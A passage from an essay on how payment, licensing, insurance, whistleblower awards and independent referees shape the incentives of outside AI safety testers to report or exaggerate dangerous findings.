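Whether testers gain by overstating danger depends partly on who pays them. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments. It resembles the central fund in Gujarat, which freed auditors from having to please the factories they audited. It would also make testers less reliant on donors who are worried about AI. But if the fund's manager preferred to rehire testers with the most striking findings, testers would again have a reason to overstate danger.

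Another idea is to license private verifiers. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that this would draw money and talent to a field whose best testers "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". An article in Fortune (2026) makes a similar case for a bill called the FRONTIER Act and suggests that insurers would eventually use the verifiers' reports. Insurers could be a useful check because they would pay for more accidents if a verifier understated the danger, and would overcharge and lose customers if it overstated the danger. This would work better for frequent small accidents than for a catastrophe that may never happen, since a false warning of one can go undetected for decades.

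The harm from a false finding also depends on what the government does with it. Under a White House plan, a review of a model would not necessarily stop its release, according to another article in Tech Policy Press. The article criticises the plan for lacking consequences and for letting the companies under review help design it. Stronger consequences would make true findings more valuable to the public, but they would also make false ones more expensive for the developer, so a dishonest tester could extort more.

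Whistleblower awards would raise the same problem inside the companies. If employees received a tenth of any fine, a $1 million fine would pay $100,000, the same reward as in the example above. Buccirossi and colleagues' conclusions imply that such awards would be safe only if the authorities could recognise false reports, which is much easier for some accusations than for others. Investigators can check a company's records to see whether it ran a safety test it claimed to have run, but they may not be able to establish whether it knew a model was dangerous. Limiting awards to accusations that investigators can check would give employees less reason to make things up.

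A developer also needs a way to contest a false finding. OpenAI's power to approve publications gives it very strong protection against mistaken reports, but could also be used to block correct ones. A week's notice, such as METR gave, is better for the public because the company can point out errors while the tester still decides what to publish. But if they still disagree about an unreleased model, readers have no way to tell who is right.

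An independent referee could help, as with jailbreak bounties. The tester would hand over the prompts, the settings and every transcript, including those in which nothing happened. The referee would rerun the test and publish how often the result recurred. In the $100,000 example, fabrication would become unprofitable if this raised the chance of exposure above one in three. The referee would also protect a tester whose true finding the developer had denied. Rerunning tests would do less about exaggeration, just as reproducing Amazon's jailbreak could not settle how much the jailbreak mattered.

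Giving more people access to AI models would also make false findings riskier to publish, because competitors could quickly try to reproduce them. Stanford HAI found that no major developer fully protected outside researchers who tested its models, and it proposed a legal safe harbour for good-faith research. The proposal was meant to uncover more real flaws, but researchers could use the same protection to check other people's claims.
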